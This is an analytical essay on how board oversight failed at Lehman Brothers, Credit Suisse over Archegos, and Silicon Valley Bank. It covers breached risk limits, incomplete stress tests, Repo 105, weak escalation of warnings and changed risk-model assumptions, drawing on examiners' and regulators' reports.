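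In 2006 Lehman began to put much more of its own money into commercial property, private equity and leveraged loans, which mostly finance takeovers and leave the borrower deep in debt. All three are hard to sell in a bad market. To allow these investments, executives raised the firm-wide risk limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007, then to $3.5 billion that September and $4 billion by the end of the year. They also changed the formula used for the first increase; the old one would have produced a limit several hundred million dollars lower.

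Lehman's average use still exceeded the limit in every month from July 2007 to February 2008, by $41 million at first and by $708 million in January. One deal accounted for much of the excess. In May 2007 Lehman agreed to join the property company Tishman Speyer in buying Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments, for about $22 billion. Lehman's part included about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", a stake it hoped to resell quickly. Staff normally counted a deal against the limit as soon as the bank committed to it, but they left this stake out for almost three months. Risk managers told Valukas that their early calculations had given unreasonable figures and that they were looking for a stable one.

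Executives treated the lower limits even more loosely. In late 2006 they stopped enforcing the cap on any single leveraged loan because it had made Lehman lose business to larger rivals. The bank then committed about $10 billion more than the cap would have allowed on 24 of its biggest loans. It eventually exceeded its limit for commercial property by 70% and its limit for leveraged loans by 100%. This was legal because the limits were Lehman's own and its executives had the authority to change them. When credit markets froze in July 2007 and Lehman struggled to fund its commitments, Ian Lowitt, then its co-chief administrative officer, wrote to a colleague that "this is why one has concentration limits".

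### What the stress tests missed

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe event, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. Lehman ran 13 or 14 such scenarios every month, but only on assets that traded freely. This excluded commercial property and private equity, in which the bank had few investments when the tests began in about 2005. It then bought a great deal of both without changing the tests. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted, apparently by mistake, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet paid out.

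In 2008 risk staff ran trials that added the missing property and private equity to the monthly tests. One trial showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which the regular tests would have counted $2 billion. Another showed $13.4 billion, of which they would have counted $2.5 billion. The regular tests had therefore been measuring about a fifth of the possible loss. Staff never showed these trials to senior management, so the executives could not have given directors the figures. In testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2010), Valukas called the regular tests meaningless at best and misleading at worst, because they gave false comfort.

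### What directors heard and what they did not

The table sets what directors heard, according to Valukas, against what executives omitted or what Lehman's own records showed.

| Subject and date | What directors heard | What executives omitted or records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, January 2007 | The firm-wide limit was rising sharply, and Lehman would invest more of its own capital | Executives had stopped enforcing the cap on single leveraged loans |
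| Mortgages, 20 March 2007 | Seven of the top 20 subprime lenders had failed or sold themselves; Lehman had tightened its own subprime lending | Lehman's mortgage analyst had warned in January that another of its lenders, Aurora, was making its riskiest loans ever |
| Limits and property, 19 June 2007 | Lehman had used an average of $2.6 billion of its $3.3 billion limit that quarter, and had agreed to buy Archstone | Daily use was already close to $3.3 billion without Archstone |
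| Stress tests, 11 September 2007 | Lehman tested its "trading portfolio" | The tests excluded many commercial property and private equity investments |
| Limits, 15 October 2007 | Lehman was over its firm-wide limit | The excess had lasted more than four months and had averaged $608 million in September |
| Stress tests, 29 January 2008 | A committee paper noted that the tests excluded "real estate owned and private equity" | Trials later that year put most of the possible losses in those assets |
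| Repo 105, to June 2008 | Nothing | Lehman had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of each of the last two quarters |
| Liquidity, 9 September 2008 | A finance committee briefing | Lehman had pledged a substantial part of its reserve to other banks |

Much of what the directors heard was true. The June figure was correct, but as a three-month average it did not show a rise in the last few weeks. The directors knew that Lehman was taking more risk, and all those Valukas asked said they had agreed with the strategy. But they did not approve Archstone in advance, and executives did not tell them about decisions to exceed the limits on particular businesses.

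The best evidence of how executives chose what to present comes from the March 2007 meeting. While preparing the slides, Lana Franks Harber, an executive in the mortgage division, told colleagues that the board was "not sophisticated around subprime market" and that Lehman's president, Joseph Gregory, did not want too much detail. She said he wanted to be candid about the risks, but also "optimistic and constructive". An early draft had a heading for "Alt-A/Alt-B" mortgages. Alt-A loans rank between prime and subprime, and some of Lehman's managers used "Alt-B" for the riskier ones that Aurora was making. In the final version, the heading was "Prime/Alt-A", and the statement beneath it still said that credit performance was "not problematic".

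Harber and the two other presenters told Valukas that they left out Aurora's riskier loans because the talk was about subprime mortgages and these loans were not subprime. The analyst who had raised the alarm agreed, pointing out that Aurora's borrowers had better credit scores. This is a fair defence of the omission, but it doesn't explain why the slide also reassured directors about Alt-A loans as a group.

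More complete board papers might not have changed much. None of the directors Valukas asked remembered noticing the January 2008 note on stress tests or hearing an officer point it out, although the former chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, said an officer had done so. Kaufman said the exclusions had not worried him, while another director, John Macomber, said he would have wanted to know about them if they were material. Directors generally said they would have liked to hear about serious and lasting breaches of limits but would not necessarily have acted. The Los Angeles Times' *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault* concluded that both officers and directors had seen the danger and chosen not to avoid it. That conclusion is persuasive about the strategy, which the board knew and backed, but less persuasive about the size of the possible losses, which nobody had shown the directors.

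### Liquidity and Repo 105

By 2008 Lehman depended on persuading lenders that it had plenty of cash and not too much debt. Executives gave the board incomplete information on both.

Lehman kept a "liquidity pool" of cash and assets that it could supposedly turn into cash at once. From June 2008 the banks that settled its trades demanded deposits and collateral, which Lehman continued to count in the pool. On 10 September Lowitt, then chief financial officer, told investors that liquidity was very strong and put the pool at $42 billion. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, a Risk.net article, reports that Lehman had pledged about $10 billion of that to four banks, and that its own analysis the evening before showed it could easily sell only $25 billion. Valukas found that two days after Lowitt's statement, less than $2 billion was readily saleable. Lowitt told the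 board on the evening of 14 September that much of the money was tied up, and the directors voted for bankruptcy at the same meeting. According to the same article, Lowitt told the examiner that he had not been very attentive to what was in the pool. A few days' warning would probably not have saved Lehman, but the directors would have known that its public statement was misleading.

Repo 105 made Lehman's debts look smaller. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank raises cash by selling securities and promising to buy them back a few days later. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the balance sheet. In a Repo 105, Lehman did the same but handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash. Accounting rules let it record this as a sale, so the securities left the balance sheet until Lehman bought them back. Lehman used Repo 105 at the end of each quarter,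 just before it published its accounts. In the second quarter of 2008, this cut its reported net leverage, roughly its assets divided by its capital, from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman's staff considered a change of 0.1 material.

No American law firm would give an opinion that these transactions were true sales, according to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, so Lehman relied on an opinion that the London firm Linklaters had written for Lehman's European business. The Economist (2010) reported that Bart McDade, who became president in June 2008 and tried to rein in the practice, had called it "another drug" that April. Valukas found that nobody had told the board about the practice, citing interviews with five directors. Richard Fuld, the chief executive and chairman, said he did not recall discussions of the programme, according to International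 Business Times' *Factbox*.

The directors came close to finding out. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president, wrote to management alleging accounting improprieties, and the audit committee told the auditor, Ernst & Young, to report every allegation he made. On 12 June Lee told the auditors about the $50 billion. They met the committee the next day and did not mention it. One of them later said the firm was still gathering data and had not finished its inquiry, although the committee had asked for allegations rather than conclusions. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Ernst & Young denied wrongdoing and blamed Lehman's problems on market conditions. The auditors already knew about Repo 105 and had not questioned it, so the committee was relying on them to report a problem with accounts they had accepted.

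### The chief risk officer loses the argument

Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's chief risk officer, opposed several of these decisions. She wanted the 2007 limit to be $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion, not $3.3 billion. She and Alex Kirk, who ran the credit business, wanted to keep the cap on single loans, but Fuld, Gregory and the head of investment banking overruled them. When the executive who vetted leveraged loans said he liked all the deals, she answered that he could like one or another but not all at once. Her staff said they had little say over Archstone. She told Valukas that she "hit the roof" when she learned that they had left its bridge equity out of the risk figures, so even she had been getting incomplete information.

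According to press reports that Valukas cited, Lehman removed Antoncic and Michael Gelband, the head of the bond and lending division, in 2007 because they opposed its growing holdings of risky investments. Valukas found that Gelband, who left that May, lost his post partly because he was not expanding the business aggressively enough, though Fuld disputed this.

Gelband's departure made other executives more cautious about speaking up. His successor, Roger Nagioff, quickly decided that the leveraged loans were far too large. But Kirk thought Gelband had lost his job partly for opposing them, and Nagioff believed he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld. He waited until 31 May to show Fuld a possible loss of $3.2 billion. Fuld was surprised and agreed to let him seek approval for cuts. Lehman committed another $25.4 billion before the lending stopped in August.

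In Valukas's account of the January, March and June 2007 board meetings, nobody tells the directors about these disputes. They heard that the limit was going up but not that the chief risk officer had wanted a much smaller rise. Lehman told its staff that Gelband was leaving over "philosophical differences" about growth, so any director who saw that announcement had a reason to ask what the differences were. After the crisis, regulators gave risk chiefs at large banks a formal reporting line to the board. That might have brought Antoncic's objections to the directors, but they liked the strategy and could still have sided with Fuld.

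### Why the directors faced no claim

Valukas found colorable claims over Repo 105 against Fuld, three chief financial officers and Ernst & Young, because Lehman had published misleading accounts. He found none against the outside directors. Lehman's charter, as Delaware law allows, shielded them from personal liability for careless decisions, so a plaintiff would have had to prove bad faith under the *Caremark* duty. Courts had mostly applied that duty to boards that failed to stop illegal conduct, but Lehman's executives had broken only internal limits. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess how much risk an investment bank takes, since that is its central business judgement.

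In the reports, executives described the extra risk as a deliberate strategy and said they were managing it prudently. Valukas saw no red flags in the reports that required further inquiry, so the reliance rule covered the directors. He also cleared the executives of misleading the board about risk, since they had told it more than once that risk was rising and that Lehman was over its limit. Yet he told Congress that the weak stress tests had deprived the board of information that might have led to more decisive action. These findings can both be right, because executives can meet the legal standard for candour and still leave out what directors most need to know.

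The reliance rule seems to weaken a director's reason to look further, because directors who ask nothing are protected but lose that protection if they ask and learn that a report is wrong. Lehman's directors needed no expertise in September 2007 to ask what share of the firm's assets the "trading portfolio" covered, but the law did not penalize them for not asking.

There is still a good case for the rule. If directors were liable for a risk department's omissions, they might veto any risk that a court could later call foolish, and they would be paying damages for what others had hidden from them. The rule also did not stop Lehman's directors from asking about Lee's letter once they knew of it, and nothing in Valukas's findings suggests that they avoided learning about Repo 105.

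Lehman's directors would have faced little extra legal risk from knowing more about most of what they missed. If they had understood the breaches of risk limits and approved them anyway, a court would probably have treated that as a business judgement too. But a director who knew about Repo 105 and let the accounts be published might have faced a claim like the one against Fuld. Directors therefore have the strongest legal incentive not to ask questions when the answers might reveal wrongdoing, which is also when shareholders most need them to ask.

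## Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2020 to 2021: warnings that stopped below the executives

In March 2021 Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, lost about $5.5 billion because one client, the investment firm Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. The group's chief risk officer and the head of the investment bank both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, the day before it defaulted. If they are right, they had no knowledge of Archegos to withhold from the board before then, unlike some senior executives at Lehman, who had known about Repo 105 and did not tell the board.

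Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The board appointed four directors of the group and its subsidiaries to investigate, and they hired the law firm Paul, Weiss. The investigators held more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents. They strongly criticized the trading business and the risk department, but none of their ten main observations concerns the board, and their finding that nobody told the directors suits the directors. *Archegos* (2023), a summary by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA of its own proceedings, supports part of that finding. FINMA concluded that nobody had informed the responsible members of the bank's executive board, and that no rule required them to look at large and risky clients on their own initiative.

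### How the bank was exposed

Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager whose earlier firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. Much of its business with Credit Suisse consisted of total return swaps, contracts that pass the gains and losses on shares to a client who does not own them. They work like this:

1. A client who wants the gains on $25,000 of shares deposits $5,000 with the bank. This deposit is the initial margin, here 20%.
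2. The bank buys $25,000 of the shares, so that its own gains cover what it may owe the client.
3. As the price moves, the bank owes the client any rise in the shares' value, and the client owes the bank any fall.
4. If the client stops paying, the bank sells the shares. The margin has to cover any further fall in the price before the bank has finished selling.

Credit Suisse set Archegos's margin as a fixed dollar amount at the start of each contract, which typically ran for two years. If the shares in a contract rose to $30,000, a margin of $5,000 would cover only 16.7% of the position. Archegos told Credit Suisse in October 2020 that its other banks recalculated margin as prices moved.

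In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut Archegos's margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. At the time, most of those swaps were bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares Archegos held through the bank. In 2020 Archegos switched to betting on rises, but the bank left the old contracts at the low rate, and by September margin on the swaps averaged 5.9%.

By March 2021 the position was worth $24 billion, more than half of Credit Suisse's equity according to FINMA. It was concentrated in a few companies, so a hurried sale would push their prices down. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in all of 2020.

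### How far the warnings travelled

Two groups of staff watched Archegos. One was a risk team inside the business that served hedge funds, and its head answered to the managers of that business. The other was the credit risk department, which was independent of the business and set two main limits:

- **Potential exposure** was an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. The limit was $20 million.
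- **Stress exposure** was the loss, after margin, in a market crash, normally a 30% fall in share prices in developed countries. The limit was $250 million, and Archegos exceeded it almost every week from July 2020.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure of $203 million | Both risk teams | The business's team was "comfortable" with the margin |
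| July 2020 | Stress exposure of $828 million | Both risk teams | They discussed new margin rules but never applied them |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of $528 million | Both risk teams | Credit risk agreed to use a milder crash scenario |
| 29 September 2020 | Stress exposure of $921 million | Counterparty committee of the investment bank | It asked to hear of any changes and set no deadline |
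| 7 and 10 December 2020 | A mention on page 47 of the appendices to a risk report | The board's risk committee, then the full board | The minutes record no discussion |
| February 2021 | Potential exposure of $529 million | The investment bank's chief risk officer, among others | The bank had just raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million; it then obtained $500 million of extra margin |
| 8 March 2021 | Stress exposure of $1.46 billion | Counterparty committee | It told staff to seek better margin terms or, failing that, $250 million |
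| 24 March 2021 | Archegos could not meet the next day's demand for cash | The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer | The bank prepared to end the contracts |

The counterparty committee was the highest body to discuss Archegos in any depth. Credit Suisse created it after another client, the hedge fund Malachite, defaulted in March 2020 and cost the bank $214 million. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer chaired the committee, and the head of equities was a member. At its first meeting, in September, the head of the business's risk team told members that the two teams had already agreed on steps to deal with the breaches. The committee did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months, while the position grew from about $9 billion to $21 billion.

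At the March meeting, members heard that the same desk's next-largest client had a position of $5 billion. They wanted Archegos to agree within a couple of weeks to margin that rose with prices. If it showed no sign of agreeing by the middle of the following week, staff were to ask for another $250 million. The terms already offered to Archegos would have required about $1.3 billion, and nobody at the meeting could later explain where the $250 million figure came from. Archegos kept postponing the discussion, and between 11 and 19 March it also withdrew $2.4 billion of accumulated gains. Both risk teams approved this because the contract entitled Archegos to the money.

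The investigators found no evidence that anyone had raised Archegos or its breaches with the directors before the default, either formally or in a conversation with the chair of the risk committee, and their report doesn't say when the board was first told. They declined to guess whether an earlier warning to the bank's leaders would have reduced the loss. Archegos might have refused to pay more margin, or defaulted sooner. But the bank never used its right to demand more margin on three days' notice, and in September 2020 the default was still almost six months away.

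### Why they stopped

The bank's rules partly explain why the warnings did not reach the executives. The counterparty committee had to refer a case to the head of the investment bank only if its members could not agree, and they agreed. A breach of the stress limit above $125 million needed approval from the investment bank's chief risk officer, but only one above $1 billion went to the global chief credit officer. A breach of several hundred million dollars could therefore stay within the investment bank without anyone breaking the escalation rules.

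The bank had two formal routes for warnings, one through the business and one through credit risk. A second route helps only if it fails independently of the first, as the calculation with five layers of management illustrated, but credit risk had adopted many of the business's arguments. In October 2020 credit risk staff asked for a temporary increase in another of Archegos's limits, partly because a sudden demand for margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship".

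Some staff objected. In September 2020 the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that he no longer trusted the business's risk team, which was "run by a salesperson learning the role". The supervisor agreed, and they pressed the team again and heard that it was making progress. The following February, the credit risk director for hedge funds wrote to senior risk officers that Archegos needed to post more margin immediately, but in the same message he assured them that he had no "acute counterparty concerns". An officer with several jobs and many emails to read could easily conclude from this that the matter needed no further attention.

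A manager lower down came closer to deliberately withholding information. The head of the business's risk team had previously handled sales to Archegos and was still its main contact. When the credit risk team asked for $1 billion of margin in February 2021, he replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and that he did not want "people up the chain thinking" Archegos had refused to cooperate. The next day, software engineers told him that the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share account would require another $3 billion if applied to its swaps. The investigators found no sign that he passed this figure to the credit risk team. He told them that the counterparty committee had approved his gradual approach, and they concluded that nobody had acted with ill intent.

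Cost cuts had weakened the staff who might have pushed harder over Archegos. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk department in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, and the bank filled most vacancies by promoting its own staff. The analyst covering Archegos in the hedge fund business's risk team was responsible for about 100 clients. Two managers jointly led the business, and each thought somebody else supervised its American swaps. Both said they were not familiar with Archegos, although they had received weekly reports featuring it since November 2019.

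### Whether harder questions would have helped

By the investigators' account, a director who asked the head of the investment bank about Archegos in January 2021 would have learned nothing from an honest answer. Asking for the headline risk figures might have been worse, because the numbers that went to risk committees were four to six weeks old, and staff had distrusted the potential exposure figure since the bank changed how it calculated it in January 2020. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the $5.5 billion loss, the bank's model estimated Archegos's potential exposure at about $220,000.

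The board's response to the Malachite default suggests that its ignorance of Archegos may have been avoidable. The directors demanded an investigation, and internal audit found that staff had paid too little attention to breaches of the same two kinds of limit. The board then ordered more audits. One of them, released in October 2020, gave credit risk a grade of C-minus and counted 1,004 unresolved breaches across the investment bank's trading clients. Market movements had caused 824 of these, which were 100 days old on average. The investigators do not say which directors read the audit. But the board could have asked the executives for a list of the clients furthest over their limits, with the size and age of each breach. Even executives who had never heard of Archegos could have got that list from their staff. Archegos's breach of its potential exposure limit remained open for 169 days.

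The list would have been less alarming in December than in March because Archegos's breaches were shrinking in late 2020. A director who noticed the name on page 47 might reasonably have accepted an assurance that staff were dealing with it. Most of the growth came in the next three months, too quickly for monthly figures to show it. The directors' best chance was therefore to ask in the autumn why so many breaches stayed open and whether a risk department that had lost so many senior people could close them.

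*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, raises a different doubt about the investigators' account. American rules require a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risks. David Mathers, the group's finance chief, was also chief executive of the two British subsidiaries that held the Archegos trades. It is not known who was responsible for the reports, so the article does not show that Mathers knew about the breaches. But it does identify a way he could have learned of them that the investigators left out.

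A board that suspects executives of withholding information can seek sources they do not control or punish concealment, but neither helps much if the executives know as little as the directors. The board then has to require that certain facts be reported upward automatically, regardless of what the managers in between think of them. After Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse began to introduce a rule that any serious breach of the potential exposure limit that staff had not resolved within five days would go to the executive board and then to the board's risk committee.

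Such a rule still depends on what executives do with the information. Credit Suisse's other scandal of 2021 involved investment funds that it ran with the financier Lex Greensill, a relationship that managers had discussed repeatedly. According to FINMA (2023), the bank repeatedly asked Greensill himself about the funds and relied on his answers, so it made partly false and overly positive statements to the regulator. Burroughes (2023) reported in *Regulator Concludes Actions Against Credit Suisse Over Greensill Saga* that FINMA then ordered a periodic review, at executive board level, of about 500 of the bank's most important business relationships.

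### What the Swiss inquiries found about the board

In March 2023 Credit Suisse came close to insolvency, and UBS took it over with the support of the Swiss authorities. Archegos was one cause among many. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) lists repeated changes of strategy, a string of scandals, and more than 11 billion Swiss francs in fines, settlements and damages between 2012 and 2022. Over the same years the bank made a total net loss of 32.3 billion francs. Clients withdrew huge sums in October 2022 after rumours spread online, and again in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

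The directors did not depend on their executives for information about these wider problems. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes an annual letter in which the regulator rated the bank and set out its expectations. FINMA discussed this letter with the board. It also met the chair, normally twice a year but monthly by 2021. Its inspectors carried out 108 reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. FINMA concluded that the bank's leaders had failed to fix organisational weaknesses that the regulator had repeatedly identified. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) went further, saying that the board and the executives had defied numerous interventions.

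FINMA and the parliamentary committee both had some reason to emphasise the bank's failings. FINMA was answering criticism of its own supervision. The committee's task was to examine the authorities, so it analysed the bank's conduct in less detail. It also questioned how effective FINMA had been, because FINMA had repeated some requests for years and rarely issued formal orders. Even so, the recorded letters and meetings make it hard to argue that directors did not know the bank managed risk badly. They could not have learned from a letter about weak controls how large Archegos had become, but it gave them good reason to check which clients were over their limits.

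## Silicon Valley Bank, 2021 to 2023: weak reports and directors who did not press

In a letter of 31 May 2022, supervisors told the directors of Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology companies, that the board received limited and inconsistent risk reports and had not challenged executives enough about them. The bank failed just over nine months later. The supervisors wrote the letter while the bank's results still looked strong, whereas most evidence about failed companies comes from people who already know the outcome.

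The Federal Reserve, which shared supervision of the bank with California's regulator, published a review of the failure in April 2023 that drew on the bank's own board papers. The Fed had an interest in stressing the directors' mistakes, and it listed the board and management first among the causes. But it also criticised its own staff at length, which makes its account of the board easier to trust.

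### Bonds that lost value and deposits that could leave

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly start-ups and the venture capital funds that back them. They raised huge sums during the pandemic boom, and the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. By the end of 2021 it held $98 billion of bonds that it intended to keep until they matured, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). About 65% of those bonds had more than five years to run.

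These bonds were very unlikely to default, but their price depended on interest rates. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5%. If new ten-year bonds then yield 4%, nobody will pay more than about $80 for the old one. The bank gets its $100 back after ten years, and accounting rules let it report the bond at cost if it plans to hold it to maturity. If it has to sell sooner to raise cash, it must recognise the loss. Silicon Valley Bank had $15.5 billion of capital at the end of 2022, so a 16% fall in the value of those $98 billion of bonds would have equalled all of it.

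Its depositors could withdraw their cash at any time. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Customers therefore had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, while start-ups were drawing down their accounts. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds, at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and needed new capital. Customers asked for $42 billion the next day. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed it.

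### The letter of 31 May 2022

The letter came from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2022). They had discussed its findings with the board on 23 May, four days before discussing them with management. The supervisors criticised both the information the directors received and the directors' response to it.

| Subject | What was wrong with the information | What the directors had not done |
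|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Limited, inconsistent and short of early-warning indicators | Challenged executives enough on the content |
| Chief risk officer (CRO) | The risk committee had held no executive sessions with the CRO | Given the CRO direct feedback; they relied heavily on the chief executive's assessment |
| Audit reports | They lacked adverse results, high-risk issues and plans to fix overdue problems | Told the auditors what they needed to see |
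| Audit coverage | The 2020 and 2021 plans left out the risk department, despite its known weaknesses | Challenged the chief auditor effectively about the gap |

The CRO was formally independent of the chief executive, Greg Becker. She reported to the board's risk committee, which could hire, evaluate and dismiss her, according to Fortune (2023). But Becker sat on that committee. Unless the directors met in executive session, without management, a CRO who thought his strategy dangerous would have had to say so in front of him, knowing that the directors relied on his opinion of her work.

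The audit papers are harder to excuse. An audit committee exists largely to hear about adverse results, so its members should have noticed that the reports lacked them. The supervisors blamed the committee as well as the auditors because it had not specified which reports it needed.

The letter's three formal findings concerned processes (the board's effectiveness, the risk management programme and internal audit) rather than the bonds. The supervisors gave the board until 31 August to plan steps that included private sessions with the heads of risk and audit, better reports, and recruitment of directors with suitable experience. A director could have carried out every step without learning how much the bank would lose if rates rose again. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise, and one director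 told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. The letter did refer to breaches of the bank's own risk measures, and an obvious response was to ask which measures had been breached, for how long, and by how much.

### Eight months without a chief risk officer

When the letter arrived, the bank had no chief risk officer. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that Laura Izurieta lacked the experience for a bank of its size, and Becker had told supervisors in February that he intended to replace her. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), citing the bank's filings, reported that she gave up the post on 29 April and moved to a non-executive transition role. The search that led to her successor, Kim Olson, lasted until December.

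A committee of senior risk officers ran the department in the meantime. Many were new and, in the supervisors' words, "still completing baseline assessments" in August. Federal rules required a bank of this size to have a CRO, but supervisors chose not to cite a violation because the search was under way. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, more than double the previous year's number, according to Banking Dive. The extra meetings could not make up for the thin reports that directors received.

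The bank had bought most of the bonds while Izurieta was in office, so the vacancy after she left does not by itself explain the failure. Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge who tried a related case in 2026, found that Izurieta had known the bank was breaching its interest-rate limits and had "virtually abdicated" her role. Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit* summarises the ruling. If Freeman is right, the directors would have learned little from private sessions with Izurieta unless they had asked about the limits. Nobody has shown that Izurieta, like Antoncic at Lehman, had objections that her board never heard.

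The vacancy probably mattered more for decisions the bank made during it. In July 2022 the bank removed the last of its hedges against rising rates, contracts that gain value when rates go up. In October it changed the assumptions it used to test how it would cope with a run. An experienced CRO might have taken either decision to the risk committee.

### How new assumptions reduced the reported risk

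The bank measured its interest rate risk in two main ways. One was the expected change in its net interest income, usually over the next year. Net interest income is roughly what a bank earns on loans and bonds minus what it pays depositors. The other was the economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything the bank owns minus that of everything it owes. This second measure captures the value a ten-year bond loses when rates rise, and the bank had breached its limits for it on and off since 2017.

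To calculate economic value, a bank must estimate how long its depositors will stay. If rates rise and customers leave their money in accounts that pay almost nothing, the bank has cheap funding for years, which offsets part of the loss on its bonds. The longer the bank assumes they will stay, the larger the offset it calculates. In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its review, calls the change poorly supported. The deposits were too new to have much history, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly.

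The review gives no figures for that change, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a bank has assets worth $200 billion and deposits worth $180 billion, so its economic value is $20 billion. Duration is roughly the percentage of its value that an asset or liability loses when rates rise by one point. If the bank's assets have a duration of four years, they lose about 4%, or $8 billion. Suppose also that the bank's own limit is a 15% fall in economic value.

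| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $8.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion, or 22%: over the limit |
| Three years | $8.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $2.6 billion, or 13%: within the limit |
| One year | $8.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.2 billion, or 31%: far over the limit |

The bank gets back within its limit by moving from the first row to the second, without selling any bonds. A director who saw only the last column would conclude that executives had cut the risk by about 40%. The third row shows what happens if depositors are less patient than the bank assumed. Silicon Valley Bank moved in that direction as its customers shifted money into accounts that paid interest. The duration of its deposits fell, and the measure breached its limits again later in 2022.

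The bank did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimated how much cash it would need in a crisis and compared this with what it could raise quickly. According to the review, the bank was about $18 billion short over 30 days at the end of August 2022, and about $23 billion short over 90 days at the end of September. In October managers reduced the cash they assumed the bank would need for loans it had promised but not yet paid out, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion. They also reduced the cash assumed for payments during the day, which cut it by about another $5 billion. The table subtracts these amounts from the August shortfall, although the October shortfall may have been different.

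| Assumptions | 30-day shortfall |
|---|---|
| The bank's test at the end of August | $18 billion |
| With less cash needed for promised loans | $10 billion |
| With less cash needed for daytime payments as well | $5 billion |
| The same, but in the worst case for early withdrawals | $32 billion |

The last row depends on an assumption that managers did not change, which was that many of the depositors who left in a crisis would wait until the second or third month. A later analysis found that dropping this assumption could add as much as $27 billion to projected withdrawals in the first 30 days. In March 2023, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

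A director who read only the October result could have seen the shortfall shrink by about 70% even though the bank had raised no cash. The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers changed the assumptions, and managers were also taking real steps, such as arranging more borrowing. But both sets of new assumptions made the bank look safer just when it was breaching a limit or failing a test. Directors could have caught this by asking what the bank had sold, borrowed or hedged to bring the number down, or by also requesting the result under the old assumptions. According to Bloomberg Law, the bank dropped the economic value measure from its last annual report, in February 2023, after publishing it for a decade, and did not explain why.

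### Whether executives withheld or directors failed to ask

The Federal Reserve concluded in its *Key Takeaways* that the full board did not receive adequate information from management and did not hold management accountable. These criticisms are in tension, because directors can plead ignorance of anything executives kept from them. The evidence differs between the bank's two main risks.

The case against management is fairly strong on liquidity. The bank failed its own stress test repeatedly from July 2022, but executives' updates to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November. At a strategy meeting on 8 and 9 November, executives gave directors their first substantial account of the year's falling deposits and proposed restructuring the balance sheet. They still described the 30-day shortfall, which breached federal rules, as "operational", meaning that the bank owned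 enough bonds but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors also treated the shortfall as operational, and in their August 2022 ratings letter they judged the bank's liquidity buffer sufficient, so directors who looked to them for a second opinion would have been further reassured. The FAA had similarly relied on Boeing's own description of MCAS. It would be harsh to expect part-time directors to reject the "operational" label when both their executives and the Federal Reserve had accepted it.

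The case against the directors is much stronger on interest rates. Reports of the breached limits reached the risk committee. The review found no evidence that anyone told the full board, but Fortune reported that the risk committee included the chair of the board and the chairs of all its committees. The people best placed to put the breaches on the full board's agenda could therefore already read about them.

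The board had also approved a poor measure of interest-rate risk. Its risk appetite statement, which set limits on the risks the bank could take, covered only net interest income, and only for a gradual one-point fall in rates over a year. It contained no limit for economic value and no test of rising rates. Executives may well have drafted the statement, but the directors adopted it, and by early 2022 it was common knowledge that rates were going up.

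When the bank breached an economic value limit, its policy required the treasurer to draw up a plan to get back within the limit and the board's finance committee to review and approve it, according to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*. Freeman found that the officers never produced a plan, and the directors on that committee could also have asked for one.

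Lack of information also does little to explain why the bank was slow to act after November. The papers for the January and February 2023 board meetings show no growing interest in the kind of restructuring that the bank rushed through in March. In December 2022, only a month after executives told them the bank needed more liquidity, the directors approved a $294 million dividend from the bank to its parent company, mainly to buy back the parent's shares.

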